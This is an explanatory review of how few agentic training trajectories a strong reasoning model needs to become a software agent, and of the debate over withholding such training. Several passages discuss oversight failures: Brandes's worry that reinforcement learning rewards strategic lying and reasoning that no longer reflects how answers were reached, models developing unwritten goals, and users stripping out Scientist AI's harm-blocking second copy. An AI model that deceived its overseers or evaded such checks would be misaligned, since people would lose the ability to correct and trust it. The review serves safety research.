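# How little training turns a strong reasoning model into an agent, and what that means for withholding agentic training

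## Agents, trajectories and how sample efficiency is measured

An AI agent is a language model that a program, called a harness, runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Without a harness, the same model writes a response to a prompt and stops.

Since 2024 developers have also built reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long written chain of thought before they answer. A developer can then add agentic training, either on records of agent runs or in interactive environments where the model tries tasks and gets results back. Withholding agentic training means training a model to reason well but leaving out this step, presumably in the hope that the model will remain poor at working autonomously. Whether this works depends largely on how much agentic training an outsider with the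 model's weights (its parameters) would have to add to get a competent agent. Researchers call this sample efficiency, and measuring it requires a record of what agents do, a training method and a measure of competence.

### Answering and acting

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of over five hundred works, describes answering a prompt as a decision process with a horizon of one step. The model emits a response $a$, a person or program gives it a score $r(a)$, and the episode ends. Training tries to maximise the expected score, $\mathbb{E}[r(a)]$.

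An agent makes many decisions, and each one can change what it faces next. At step $t$ it gets an observation $o_t$, which shows only part of the state of the world $s_t$. It picks an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state that depends on $s_t$ and $a_t$. Training has to maximise the expected total reward over the whole run, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)]$, where $\gamma$ is just below 1, so later rewards count a little less. Zhang and colleagues also split the model's outputs into text, such as reasoning, which does not change the world, and environment actions, which fetch information or change the world, for example by deleting a file.

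Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, apply these terms to software repair. The hidden state is everything on the machine, including files, source code and running processes. An observation is whatever a command prints. An action is a stretch of reasoning that ends in one command. Since the model cannot see the state directly, it chooses each action based on the whole history $h_t$, which lists every earlier observation and action in order, followed by the newest observation $o_t$. Their harness offers ordinary shell commands, an editing command, search tools and a `submit` command that ends the run.

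*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes "agentless" workflows, which fall between one-shot question answering and agents. A fixed program prompts the model to find the faulty file, then to write a fix, then to write a test. Each prompt is a one-shot question, and the program determines the next step. A model can therefore repair real bugs without acting as an agent. The Kimi-Dev project trained a model this way before turning it into an agent.

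### A short run on a small bug

Golubev and colleagues publish a complete example run, which they showed to their starting model as a demonstration. The first observation, $o_0$, consists of a shell prompt and a bug report containing a Python script that should print the first ten prime numbers but does not.

The model writes a sentence or two of reasoning and a command that creates an empty file. It then pastes the script into the file, and the harness returns a numbered listing. Its third command runs the script, which prints 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13. The model identifies 4, 6, 8 and 9 as wrong and traces them to the loop over possible divisors, which stops one short because Python's `range` excludes its upper bound. Its fourth command replaces line 4 of the file with `for i in range(2, int(n**0.5) + 1):`. The fifth runs the script again, which now prints 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19,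 23, 29. For its sixth action, the model works through a short checklist and issues `submit`.

The trajectory $\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_5, a_5)$ is the full record of that run. It contains six observations and six actions, and the actions include the reasoning. It is plain text that anyone can store, copy and use to train another model.

Runs on real repositories follow the same pattern but involve much more searching. One of the tasks that Golubev and colleagues use comes from DeepChem, a chemistry library, where a dataset still reports its old size after a user removes a row. The reference fix adds one line that sets a flag about the dataset's metadata. Most of the work is finding where that line belongs, which involves searching for the function, opening the file, running the reporter's example, editing the code and running the example again. The agent does not see the test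 that decides success, which checks that the size drops from ten rows to nine.

The loop also breaks because of formatting errors. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the open model that Golubev and colleagues started from, often described the right next step but then formatted the command so that the harness could not extract it, or issued several commands in one turn when the harness accepted only one. A low agent score can therefore result from poor formatting as well as a lack of skill at the task, and training would probably fix the formatting much faster.

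### Training on runs

The simpler method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the actions in recorded trajectories. A language model produces text token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one), so the probability it gives to a whole action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded actions more probable, by minimising

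$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\sum_{k=1}^{|a_t|} \log \pi_\theta(a_{t,k} \mid h_t, a_{t,<k})$$

where $a_{t,k}$ is the $k$-th token of action $t$, $a_{t,<k}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability. Suppose an action has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.36 and the action contributes $-\log 0.36 \approx 1.02$ to the loss. If training lifts the middle token to 0.9, the contribution falls to about 0.43.

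The sum runs only over the model's own reasoning and commands. Tool results are part of the context $h_t$, but a mask removes them from the loss so that the model isn't trained to predict what a computer will print. In the run on prime numbers, the model would learn to write the edit to line 4 but not the wrong list of primes. Golubev and colleagues also masked every action that had caused a formatting error, so that the model would not learn to repeat those actions.

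The trajectories usually come from a stronger model, the teacher. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which is to run the teacher on many tasks, test each result, and fine-tune the weaker model on the successful runs. Golubev and colleagues used no teacher and instead collected the starting model's own rare successes.

Reinforcement learning replaces the recorded examples with the model's own attempts. The model tries a task, a test suite checks the final state of the code, and the whole run gets a reward $R(\tau)$ of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Golubev and colleagues draw ten attempts at each task and compare every attempt with the group:

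$$\hat{A}^{(i)} = \frac{R(\tau^{(i)}) - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \delta}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average reward of the ten, $\sigma_R$ is their standard deviation and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If three attempts pass, $\bar{R}$ is 0.3, each success gets a weight of about $+1.5$ and each failure about $-0.65$. If all ten pass or all ten fail, every weight is zero and the method drops the group, since it carries no signal about which behaviour was better. In its basic form the update then pushes the parameters in the direction

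$$\sum_i \hat{A}^{(i)} \sum_t \sum_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^{(i)}_{t,k} \mid h^{(i)}_t, a^{(i)}_{t,<k})$$

These are the same log-probabilities as in the supervised loss, each multiplied by a weight. Supervised fine-tuning gives every recorded action the same positive weight, while reinforcement learning raises the probability of actions from runs that did better than average and lowers the probability of the rest. The version used in practice also clips each update to limit how much the model changes in one step, and reduces the reward for runs that go on too long.

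The formula gives every step in a run the same weight, so an excellent diagnosis in a run that ended with a typo gets the same negative weight as the typo. Golubev and colleagues call this a fundamental difficulty of the method, and it is one reason reinforcement learning tends to use so many attempts.

### What counts as little training

Sample efficiency is how few training examples a model needs to reach a given score. Write $S(M, n)$ for the score of starting model $M$ after fine-tuning on $n$ trajectories, on a fixed test with a fixed harness. Then

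$$N(M, s) = \min\{\, n : S(M, n) \geq s \,\}$$

is the smallest number of trajectories with which $M$ reaches score $s$. One model is more sample-efficient than another at $s$ if its $N$ is smaller. $N$ can be zero, if the model reaches $s$ in a harness with no agentic training, and it can be undefined, if no amount of such data gets it there.

Nobody measures $N$ exactly, since that would take a separate training run for every value of $n$. The Kimi-Dev group came closest. They shuffled 5,016 trajectories and cut nested subsets of 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000. They took four versions of one model from successive stages of its earlier training, fine-tuned each one separately on every subset, and scored the results. They also scored each version with no fine-tuning and after a single update step. This method gives only a range for $N$. If a model misses $s$ at 200 trajectories and reaches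 it at 500, its $N$ is above 200 and at most 500. The score also doesn't always rise with $n$. One of the four versions dropped markedly at 200 trajectories, so a first crossing of $s$ can be a fluke.

$N$ also depends on factors other than its two arguments, including the teacher, the harness and the choice of which runs to keep. SWE-smith capped each task at three trajectories because models trained on many solutions of the same easy tasks did worse. Trajectory counts from different projects are therefore not directly comparable.

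A count of trajectories also leaves out most of the resources that training uses. To get 5,016 trajectories, the SWE-smith group made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 tasks, and 6,457 of those attempts succeeded. That is about three and a half teacher runs per training example. They capped spending at two dollars per attempt, so the attempts cost at most about $36,000. The count leaves out even more with reinforcement learning. Golubev and colleagues used no teacher trajectories, so their count is zero, but they ran more than 100 rounds on a cluster of 128 GPUs, and each round drew ten attempts at each of 300 tasks (100 in the later stage). That comes to at least 100,000 attempts. The definition of $N$ carries over to reinforcement learning if $n$ counts attempts, but the result isn't comparable with a count of demonstrations.

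Training data can also be measured in tokens. In the Kimi-Dev experiments, the full set of 5,016 trajectories came to about 403 million tokens, or some 80,000 per trajectory, which is the length of a short novel. The smaller subsets give similar averages. These counts probably include text that was cut off in training, because the team capped the context at 64,000 tokens. Golubev and colleagues trained first with a limit of 65,000 tokens and then with 131,000, which suggests that their trajectories were of the same order of length. A hundred trajectories is therefore around eight million tokens.

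The token count doesn't determine computing time either. The harness sends the whole history back to the model at every turn, so the tokens processed grow with the square of the number of turns, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research group Epoch AI runs its tests. By the end of a 50-turn run that adds 1,600 tokens per turn, the history is 80,000 tokens long and the model has processed about two million, though providers can store and reuse much of that. The same 100 trajectories also take far more computing on a model with 72 billion parameters than on one with 7 billion.

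### SWE-bench Verified

The score $s$ in most of these studies comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports ("issues") from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The original SWE-bench contained many tasks that no one could fairly solve, so OpenAI hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 of its tasks (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). OpenAI discarded a task if any of its three reviewers found a serious flaw, which removed 68.3% of the sample.

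For each task, the agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not get the tests, which come in two sets. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second passes on the old code and should still pass after the fix, to catch repairs that break something else. A task counts as resolved only if both sets pass, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved.

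Most of the tasks are small. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the developers who checked the 500 tasks estimated that 39% would take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes, another 52% would take under an hour, and only three would take more than four hours. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, a web framework. A model with a resolve rate of 50% can fix half of a collection of short, well-described Python bugs, but its score does not measure how it would do on a week of work.

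Reported resolve rates can also measure different things. Pass@1 is the resolve rate with one attempt per task. Pass@10 counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts passes the hidden tests, so it is much higher (58.4% against 39.0% for the final model of Golubev and colleagues). Users could not achieve the higher rate, because picking the correct patch out of ten requires the hidden tests. Some systems make many attempts and choose among them with tests that the model writes itself, which is legitimate but takes a lot of compute. The public SWE-bench leaderboard mixes these systems with simple agent loops. Brand and Denain recommend watching pass@1 because it is closest to what a user of a coding tool experiences, and $N(M, s)$ makes most sense with pass@1 as $s$.

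The harness also affects scores. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 62.3% of the tasks in one harness and 70.2% in a custom one. Scores vary by chance too. At a true rate of 40%, a single pass through 500 tasks has a standard error of about two percentage points, and a pass through the 50-task subset that Golubev and colleagues used for quick checks has a standard error of about seven. A three-point difference between two subset sizes may therefore be due to chance.

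A more serious problem came to light in February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its reasoning model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. For instance, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the issue did not describe. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical routine, but its tests check the repair of three. Another 5.1% had other defects.

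That works out to 82 tasks, about 16% of the benchmark, so an honest and perfect programmer might score at most about 84%. In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated an error rate of 5 to 10% from a smaller sample. The auditors' figure seems more reliable, because they had six reviewers per task and a much stronger reason to check carefully. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the answers in training. It had one model question three others (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix, or word-for-word details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to its contents.

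Passing the tests can also overstate a patch's quality. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review patches that had passed the automatic grader and decide whether they would accept them. They would have rejected many of these pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project's code.

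The ceiling does little damage to measurements of $N$, because fine-tuned open models mostly score between 20% and 60%, well below the scores at which flawed tasks cause most failures. Comparisons between starting models are also fairly reliable, since every model faces the same flawed tests. Contamination is the bigger worry. Suppose a starting model partly memorized a Django fix in pretraining and fails only because it cannot operate the harness. A hundred trajectories that teach it the harness would then let it produce the memorized fix, and $N$ would be smaller than on unfamiliar code. That error makes withholding look less effective than it is. Golubev and colleagues guarded against it by also testing on newer tasks from a separate collection, SWE-rebench, and such results deserve more weight than a SWE-bench Verified score alone.

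### What a developer would leave out

Withholding agentic training means keeping it out of the model's weights. A company that only blocks tool use in its own product has not done this, because anyone with the weights can write a harness, which can be as simple as Epoch AI's loop with a command line and a few editing tools. Agentic training can enter at several points, and the developer has to leave it out at each.

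Agentic training can enter during pretraining, if the text includes logs of agents at work, or during a later phase of pretraining on a narrower selection of text, often called mid-training. In supervised fine-tuning, which comes next, a developer withholding agentic training would leave out trajectories but could keep worked solutions to mathematics problems. Agentic training is harder to distinguish in reinforcement learning, which follows. The Kimi-Dev group trained their model on bug fixes with a reward from running the tests, but the model wrote each fix in one go and never got a result back to act on. That stage does not count as agentic training when the term is defined as training on trajectories or in interactive environments.

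Their mid-training counts at least partly as agentic training. About 80 billion of its roughly 150 billion tokens came from synthetic data with "reasoning and agentic interaction patterns", made up of 20 billion tokens repeated four times. So the model had already been trained on many records of interaction before anyone fine-tuned it as an agent, even though its makers call its training agentless. This makes it a poor stand-in for a model whose developer strictly withheld agentic training, and its $N$ may be smaller as a result.

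A developer could withhold agentic training strictly, by filtering agent logs out of every training stage, or loosely, by skipping only the reinforcement learning in interactive environments. Each choice leaves a different starting model $M$, and so a different $N(M, s)$ for anyone who tries to restore the missing training.

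## Three views of what withholding agentic training achieves

Researchers disagree about how large $N(M, s)$ is for a strong reasoning model, and about whether a large $N$ would make withholding a good idea. Some expect outsiders to restore the missing training quickly, so that withholding only delays autonomy. Others think language models learn sustained goal pursuit only if someone deliberately trains them to, so leaving that training out keeps their autonomy low. Still others worry that withholding lets unused ability build up until someone releases it all at once. Most of these arguments date from 2023 to early 2025, and they often rest on predictions of results that researchers have only since begun to measure.

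### Withholding only delays autonomy

Four premises together imply that withholding buys time and little else:

1. A strong reasoning model already has the skills that make up an agent's work.
2. It lacks only a way of working, which a few examples can teach.
3. Outsiders can get those examples, and environments to practise in.
4. Somebody who has the weights will use them.

Different people have argued for different premises, and the conclusion needs all four.

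The run on the prime-number script shows what "component skills" means. The model had to read Python and trace the wrong output to the faulty loop. A reasoning model that had never operated a harness could do both if a person pasted the script and its output into a prompt. The agentic part was deciding to run the script before editing it, running it again afterwards, and only then submitting.

Some people who want less agency in AI accept something close to this premise. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a suitable program can make even a plain pretrained language model pursue a goal. The program puts the goal into the prompt at each turn, and the model samples what a person with that goal would probably have written. Pretraining text describes many people pursuing goals, so the model has many examples to draw on.

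If the model already has the skills, agentic training only has to teach it a set of habits: issuing one command at a time, looking at the result, checking a fix before submitting it, and going back when something fails. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMI*, claim that a small number of good demonstrations can teach a model to work this way, and they trained on only 78. Under what they call the Agency Efficiency Principle, careful selection of demonstrations matters more than the volume of data. Earlier, LIMA (2023) had taught a pretrained model to behave as a helpful assistant with 1,000 hand-picked examples, and LIMO (2025) had produced large gains in mathematical reasoning with 817, about 1% of the data that such training usually takes. Xiao and colleagues took these results as a sign that agency might follow the same pattern.

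Long chains of thought offer another precedent. Prompts such as "let's think step by step" could get early models to write out short arguments, but not to carry out extended search, in which a model tries an approach, sees it fail, avoids similar approaches from then on, and may continue for something like 100,000 tokens. Extended search appeared only after developers used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Once such models existed, other researchers could copy the skill with little data, as a project called s1 did with about 1,000 recorded chains of thought. In early 2025 a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, predicted the same for other abilities. Developers would release open weights that looked harmless, and a new set of 1,000 examples would later unlock abilities that had seemed out of the model's reach at release.

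The premise about supply depends partly on what other developers do. As long as some companies sell capable agents, anyone can run those agents on tasks and record the trajectories, as the SWE-smith group did for at most about $36,000. Tasks are plentiful too, and Xiao and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 write some of theirs from public pull requests on GitHub. If every developer withheld agentic training, outsiders would have no strong agent to copy. They could still use reinforcement learning, which needs only tasks and a way to check the results, or train on the starting model's own rare successes, as Golubev and colleagues did.

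Seth Herd, who writes about the alignment of language-model agents, argued for the last premise in a reply to *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, which Brandes posted on LessWrong in December 2024. Herd agreed that it would be far safer not to turn these models into agents. But he thought that a smart enough model needs little more than a prompt telling it to keep pursuing a goal with the tools provided, and that people want a system that does their work instead of one that tells them what to do. He didn't expect laws to stop this, because people would build agents illegally or from countries without such laws. Herd's claim is stronger than the argument requires, because if a prompt is enough, $N$ is zero and no fine-tuning is needed.

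On this view, the delay lasts about as long as it takes someone to obtain the weights, collect examples and run the training. The fine-tuned model only has to be good enough for its new owner's purposes, even if it doesn't match the best commercial agent. The argument applies only when outsiders can get the weights. If a developer keeps a model on its own servers and offers no fine-tuning, outsiders can still put it in a harness, but they can't train it further until the weights leak or someone steals them.

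### Withholding holds autonomy back

In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) expects AI to keep progressing, but expects none of the known ways of improving it to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. His view was provisional because he was waiting to see what better agents would do later that year. Commenters on the post debated whether language models have learned agency at all.

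The sceptical argument was that if pretraining had taught models to pursue goals, somebody would have found a way to bring it out. The prompt "Let's think step by step" improved benchmark scores almost as soon as people tried it, an early sign that models could reason at more length. By early 2025 nobody had found a comparable trick for agency. Telling a model to be madly obsessed with its goal did not make it a better agent. Larger models had not helped much either. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had brought such a large change in kind that the sceptic expected agency to appear in GPT-4 if it was ever going to appear without special training, but GPT-4 seemed like a sharper GPT-3.5. The sceptic still gave about a 20% chance that some simple trick would work.

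An opponent in the same debate thought the sceptic was looking for the wrong evidence, since prompting models to "think step by step" had not brought out long reasoning either. The opponent also argued that light training can bring out an ability in a much smaller model than would develop it without that training. Suppose agency would appear on its own only in a hypothetical GPT-8. GPT-5.5 might already have most of what it needs, and 1,000 trajectories might be enough to bring out agency, but nobody would have those trajectories yet. Someone would have to collect them from GPT-8 or find a way to train GPT-5.5 directly with reinforcement learning.

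The opponent also argued that an ability nobody can elicit can't control what the model does, so the model will not act on it until someone supplies the withheld training.

Another argument is that text is a poor source for learning agency because it contains few complete first-hand accounts of long projects, with every decision and its result in order. Humans don't need such examples because evolution gave them an instinct for pursuing long-term goals, and later learning builds on it. Language models lack this instinct and can't easily reconstruct it from their training data, so they acquire only the fragments of long-term agency that training happens to produce.

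Some researchers add that a pretrained model has only predicted text that other people wrote, and that its predictions never changed what it read next. They compare this with an experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised pairs of kittens so that one walked around a chamber while the other rode in a gondola and saw the same views. The riding kitten did not put out its paws when the experimenters lowered it, and it did not avoid visible drops. A model that has only read about acting might have similar trouble acting. The researchers who make this comparison are mainly interested in scientific taste, and they also report that training after pretraining changes a model's behaviour a lot while barely changing its weights. So the comparison is a reason to expect this trouble, but it doesn't show how much training would fix it.

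Brandes argues that pretraining rewards a language model for writing what a human would plausibly write next, which creates only weak pressure to exceed human ability. He sees no reason for such a model to plan ahead, lie strategically or become agentic. He is comfortable with programs that chain together many calls to such a model, because each call does little and people can read the text passed between them. Reinforcement learning on hard problems, by contrast, reinforces any chain of text that ends in the right answer. It therefore also reinforces the planning and strategy that led there, and the written reasoning no longer has to reflect how the model reached its answer.

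Another commenter asked why this worry didn't apply equally to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which commonly trains models on people's ratings of their responses. Brandes replied that planning ahead helps a model solve a complex problem but does little to make a short text more pleasing. He therefore objects mainly to what he calls open-ended reinforcement learning, which aims to make the model more capable.

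Brandes draws the line earlier than a developer who withholds only agentic training. He objects to the training that produced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, so his objection applies to a strong reasoning model even if it has had no agentic training. But in the replies he agreed that reinforcement learning on real-world tasks is far more dangerous than reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which he considers more dangerous than pure language modelling. Someone who accepts this ranking still has a reason to withhold agentic training from a model that reasons well.

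Brandes doesn't predict how long agents would take to arrive without reinforcement learning. Another LessWrong commenter thought that without it, or some other scheme that deliberately induces agency, agents probably wouldn't arrive for a long time, if ever. Someone objected that a perfect question-answering system would be easy to turn into an agent. A program could ask it for the best action towards a goal, carry out the action, report the result and ask again. The commenter who made the prediction replied that this counted as a deliberate scheme. A third participant pointed out that in that case the cautious developer would not get agents for a long time, but somebody else would get them.

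Bengio and colleagues make a more systematic case for building AI without agency. They describe agency as resting on three properties, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing, but a classifier that has only learned to report accurate probabilities does not. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. They argue that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers of loss of control, so removing any one would mitigate most of them. On this view, a developer could keep the intelligence and leave out the goals.

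Their proposed system, Scientist AI, has two parts. A world model generates theories about what caused the observations in its data. An inference machine then estimates the probability of a possible answer $Y$ given a question $X$ by averaging over those theories. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will cause harm, the system should estimate the probability of harm at about 50% instead of picking a theory. In principle each question has one correct probability, so the system has no freedom to choose an answer for its effect on the world. It also has no persistent memory that could carry a goal from one question to the next.

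Building Scientist AI differs a lot from omitting agentic training from an ordinary language model. Language models learn by imitating people, people have goals, and a prompt can evoke a character who pursues them. Bengio and colleagues therefore want eventually to train Scientist AI from scratch. They would fine-tune an existing frontier model only as a short-term measure, to estimate the risk of actions that other AI agents propose. *Goals Without Authors*, from LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, similarly argues that models develop "implicit agency" through training, because their makers' explicit intentions don't fully determine their behaviour. If that is right, a language model whose developer withheld only trajectories and interactive environments may still have some goals of its own.

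Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers with an outside program, and feeding back the results. They propose using a second copy of the system to block an answer when the estimated probability of harm is too high, and add that such technical measures need support from laws and treaties. Someone who runs the weights on their own machines could leave out the second copy, so the defence is much stronger for a system that its developer hosts.

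People who expect withholding to work usually assume that agency can vary separately from intelligence. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* bases a regulatory proposal on this assumption. It breaks agency down into how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates, and how persistently it pursues a goal, and it proposes measuring and adjusting agency through the model's internal representations. If that works, regulators could limit agency directly, without controlling the training data.

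### Withholding stores up fast progress

In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that neglecting agents could make AI progress more abrupt later. He was explaining why ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, should publish more of what it learned about language-model agents, despite the objection that publishing would help people build better agents sooner.

Christiano pointed out that companies were investing billions of dollars in scaling up language models. If they were spending only millions on agents, and agents mattered a lot for overall performance, then small additional investments could produce large improvements. He called this situation an overhang and compared it to dry tinder. As the incentives to build agents grew, companies would rush to invest and quickly make all the easy improvements. Working on agents earlier would leave fewer of those improvements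 for later.

He guessed that if better agents accelerate AI progress by one day now, they would slow later progress by about half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that an extra day once AI systems are very powerful would be worth about twice as much as an extra day in 2023, and in many cases much more. The later day would be worth more because researchers could then study failures in systems closer to the dangerous ones, and because governments seem to respond mainly to what AI can already do.

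Let $g$ be the number of days that come back later for each day of acceleration now, and let $v$ be the value of a later day relative to a present one. Speeding up agents by a day has a net value of $gv - 1$. With Christiano's guesses this is $0.5 \times 2 - 1 = 0$, which is why he called the sign ambiguous. Withholding pushes in the opposite direction, so a day of delay is worth

$$1 - gv$$

Christiano's central guesses also give withholding a value of zero. If $g$ is 0.2, a day of delay is worth 0.6 of a present day. If $g$ is 0.9, it is worth $-0.8$, so withholding does harm. Raising $v$ to 3 while keeping $g$ at 0.5 gives $-0.5$. The result depends almost entirely on $g$ and $v$, which nobody has measured and which Christiano presented as guesses.

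Christiano also expected progress in agents to attract more investment to AI as a whole, which would leave less time to react to risks. He thought technical factors would probably matter more to the success of agents than the amount of money, which weakens the tinder argument. Accelerating everything by one day brings the end of the process forward by exactly one day, so $g$ has to average zero across all the inputs to AI progress. He expected it to be positive for neglected areas, such as agents in 2023, and well below zero for improvements in computing hardware. He tentatively thought better agent design was good on balance, but he would have hesitated to accelerate agents for the sake of safety and considered it a poor use of effort.

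Christiano was writing about an industry that underinvested in agents, not about one developer leaving agentic training out of one model. If other companies keep improving their agents, the techniques, tasks and teacher models improve with them, and the only reserve is in the withheld model. That reserve is the gap between $S(M, 0)$, the model's score without agentic training, and $S(M, n)$, its score after $n$ trajectories. Suppose one reasoning model scores 10% in a harness without agentic training and 30% after 500 trajectories, and its stronger successor scores 15% and 60%. The score without training has risen by only 5 points, but the gain from the same 500 trajectories has grown from 20 points to 45. A regulator who looked only at the scores without training would have had little warning of that larger gain.

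Christiano's main reason for publishing also applies here. He thought that people who underestimate what AI can do take too few precautions, and that a realistic improvement in their understanding could reduce risk by tens of percent. A developer that withholds agentic training can avoid part of this problem by fine-tuning a private copy of the model as an agent and reporting the result. Without such a test, outsiders won't learn how much more capable the model would be with agentic training.

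Other writers have described similar reserves. In *The Agency Overhang*, agency means the ability to make and carry out complex plans, such as running a software company or a programme of cancer research. The concern is that models acquire knowledge and fast reasoning well before this ability, and that the right training environment or a well-designed program around the model could close the gap suddenly. *LLMs as a planning overhang* adds that a model can contribute to the problem without becoming an agent. A goal-directed system with poor judgement would once have been about as dangerous as a person who plans badly and has little influence. If it can query a strong planning model, it becomes much more effective, without anyone fine-tuning the planner.

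Christiano also thought that language-model agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. Such an agent breaks a task into steps that people can understand, and its parts exchange text that people can read. The agent could therefore reach a given level of ability with a weaker underlying model, whose hidden reasoning is less of a threat. If he is right, a developer who withholds agentic training and keeps scaling up the underlying model may be taking the riskier path.

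A critic in the comments doubted that agents would continue to work this way, because breaking tasks into readable pieces had barely improved performance on any task the critic knew of. The critic thought companies were more likely to train models end to end in complicated, game-like environments, and that planning would then happen inside the model, where people couldn't easily inspect it. Christiano expected the gains from tools and written reasoning to keep growing, and end-to-end training to add only a little. He revised the post to clarify that he was arguing for better understanding of agents and better programs around them, not for better end-to-end training. The industry has since worked heavily on training agents by reinforcement learning, as the survey by Zhang and colleagues shows, which is closer to what the critic predicted. Reasoning in readable text and the use of tools have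 also remained central, as Christiano expected.

In 2023, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to keep the safer kind of language-model agent. He distinguished agency that comes from scaffolding (roughly, the harness and its prompts) from agency that comes from fine-tuning. A scaffolded agent's goal is written in a prompt and its plans are also text, so a person can read or change them. Fine-tuning a model for success at whole tasks may select for goals that no one wrote down and no one knows how to find. He compared fine-tuning to on-the-job training and scaffolding to a good management structure, and he expected most developers to use both.

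He suggested that developers could fine-tune models to give truthful and helpful answers, but should avoid fine-tuning them to achieve results in the outside world. Agency would come from scaffolding instead. Withholding would then serve a different purpose, which is to keep an agent's goals readable even if the agent is quite capable. The plan would also use up some of Christiano's reserve, since people would still be building and improving agents. Cotton-Barratt warned that competition will push developers towards end-to-end training if it works much better, as general methods that use more computing power often have in the history of AI. He hoped that readable scaffolds would work well enough for developers to accept a norm against end-to-end training.

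### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement is about factual questions that experiments could answer, such as whether a strong reasoning model has latent agentic skill. Researchers can test a model that has had no agentic training in a harness, then see how much a very small amount of training improves it. A good score before that training would be strong evidence that the model already had the skill, but a poor score would be less conclusive because formatting errors alone can cause one.

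The amount of training needed matters just as much. The case that withholding only delays autonomy is strong if $N$ is a few hundred trajectories, and much weaker if $N$ is hundreds of thousands of attempts in carefully built environments. The overhang argument also depends on how the effect of a fixed amount of training changes as models get better at reasoning. If 500 trajectories add about 20 points to every generation of models, withholding does delay autonomy, but the eventual jump isn't growing.

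People may disagree most about long tasks. A sceptic about latent agency could accept that 100 examples teach a model to fix short Python bugs, and still doubt that they teach it to run a project for a month. In one LessWrong exchange, both sides agreed that staying on track over long tasks was the ability to watch. One expected it to keep improving as developers trained models in increasingly varied environments, because the skill would transfer between them. The other saw little progress so far and expected little in the next few years.

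The effect of withholding agentic training also depends on who can add it later. If a hobbyist can do it with a rented GPU and a public dataset, withholding gives very little protection once the weights are public. If it takes a large company, withholding still keeps autonomous agents away from most people, though such a company could probably train its own agent anyway. The number of people who can supply the training also affects how suddenly an overhang would be released. If thousands of small groups added agentic training to each new open model, they would release the overhang gradually, and everyone would see roughly how large it was. If only a few organisations could do it, and did it in private, the change could be abrupt and hard to foresee.

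## How much agentic skill a strong reasoner already has

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of Kimi-Dev as agents. The versions differ only in their earlier training, so a difference in $N$ between them measures how much agentic skill that training had already supplied. This is the most direct test so far of the premise that a strong reasoner already has the skills an agent needs.

### Four versions of one model

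All four versions descend from Qwen2.5-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters. The base version had its pretraining and nothing else.

Mid-training used about 150 billion additional tokens, built from GitHub pull requests. About 50 billion of them paired a problem report with the final patch, in the prompt format of the agentless workflow. Another 20 billion kept the programmers' separate commits in order, each with its message. The remaining 80 billion were the repeated synthetic data.

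The reasoning version then learned to write long chains of thought from examples in which DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, looked for the files that caused bugs and wrote fixes and tests.

The team trained the final version, Kimi-Dev, with reinforcement learning on one-shot repairs. They began with about 1,200 problems that the model could solve at least once in 16 attempts, and added harder ones as it improved. By the end it resolved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified with a single patch, and 60.4% when it wrote 40 patches and 40 tests and chose the patch that did best on those tests.

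Fine-tuning a version on the SWE-smith trajectories, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated, took between a few minutes and two hours. After fine-tuning on all 5,016 trajectories, the final version resolved 48.6% of the tasks as an agent with one attempt at each, about the same as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (49.0%).

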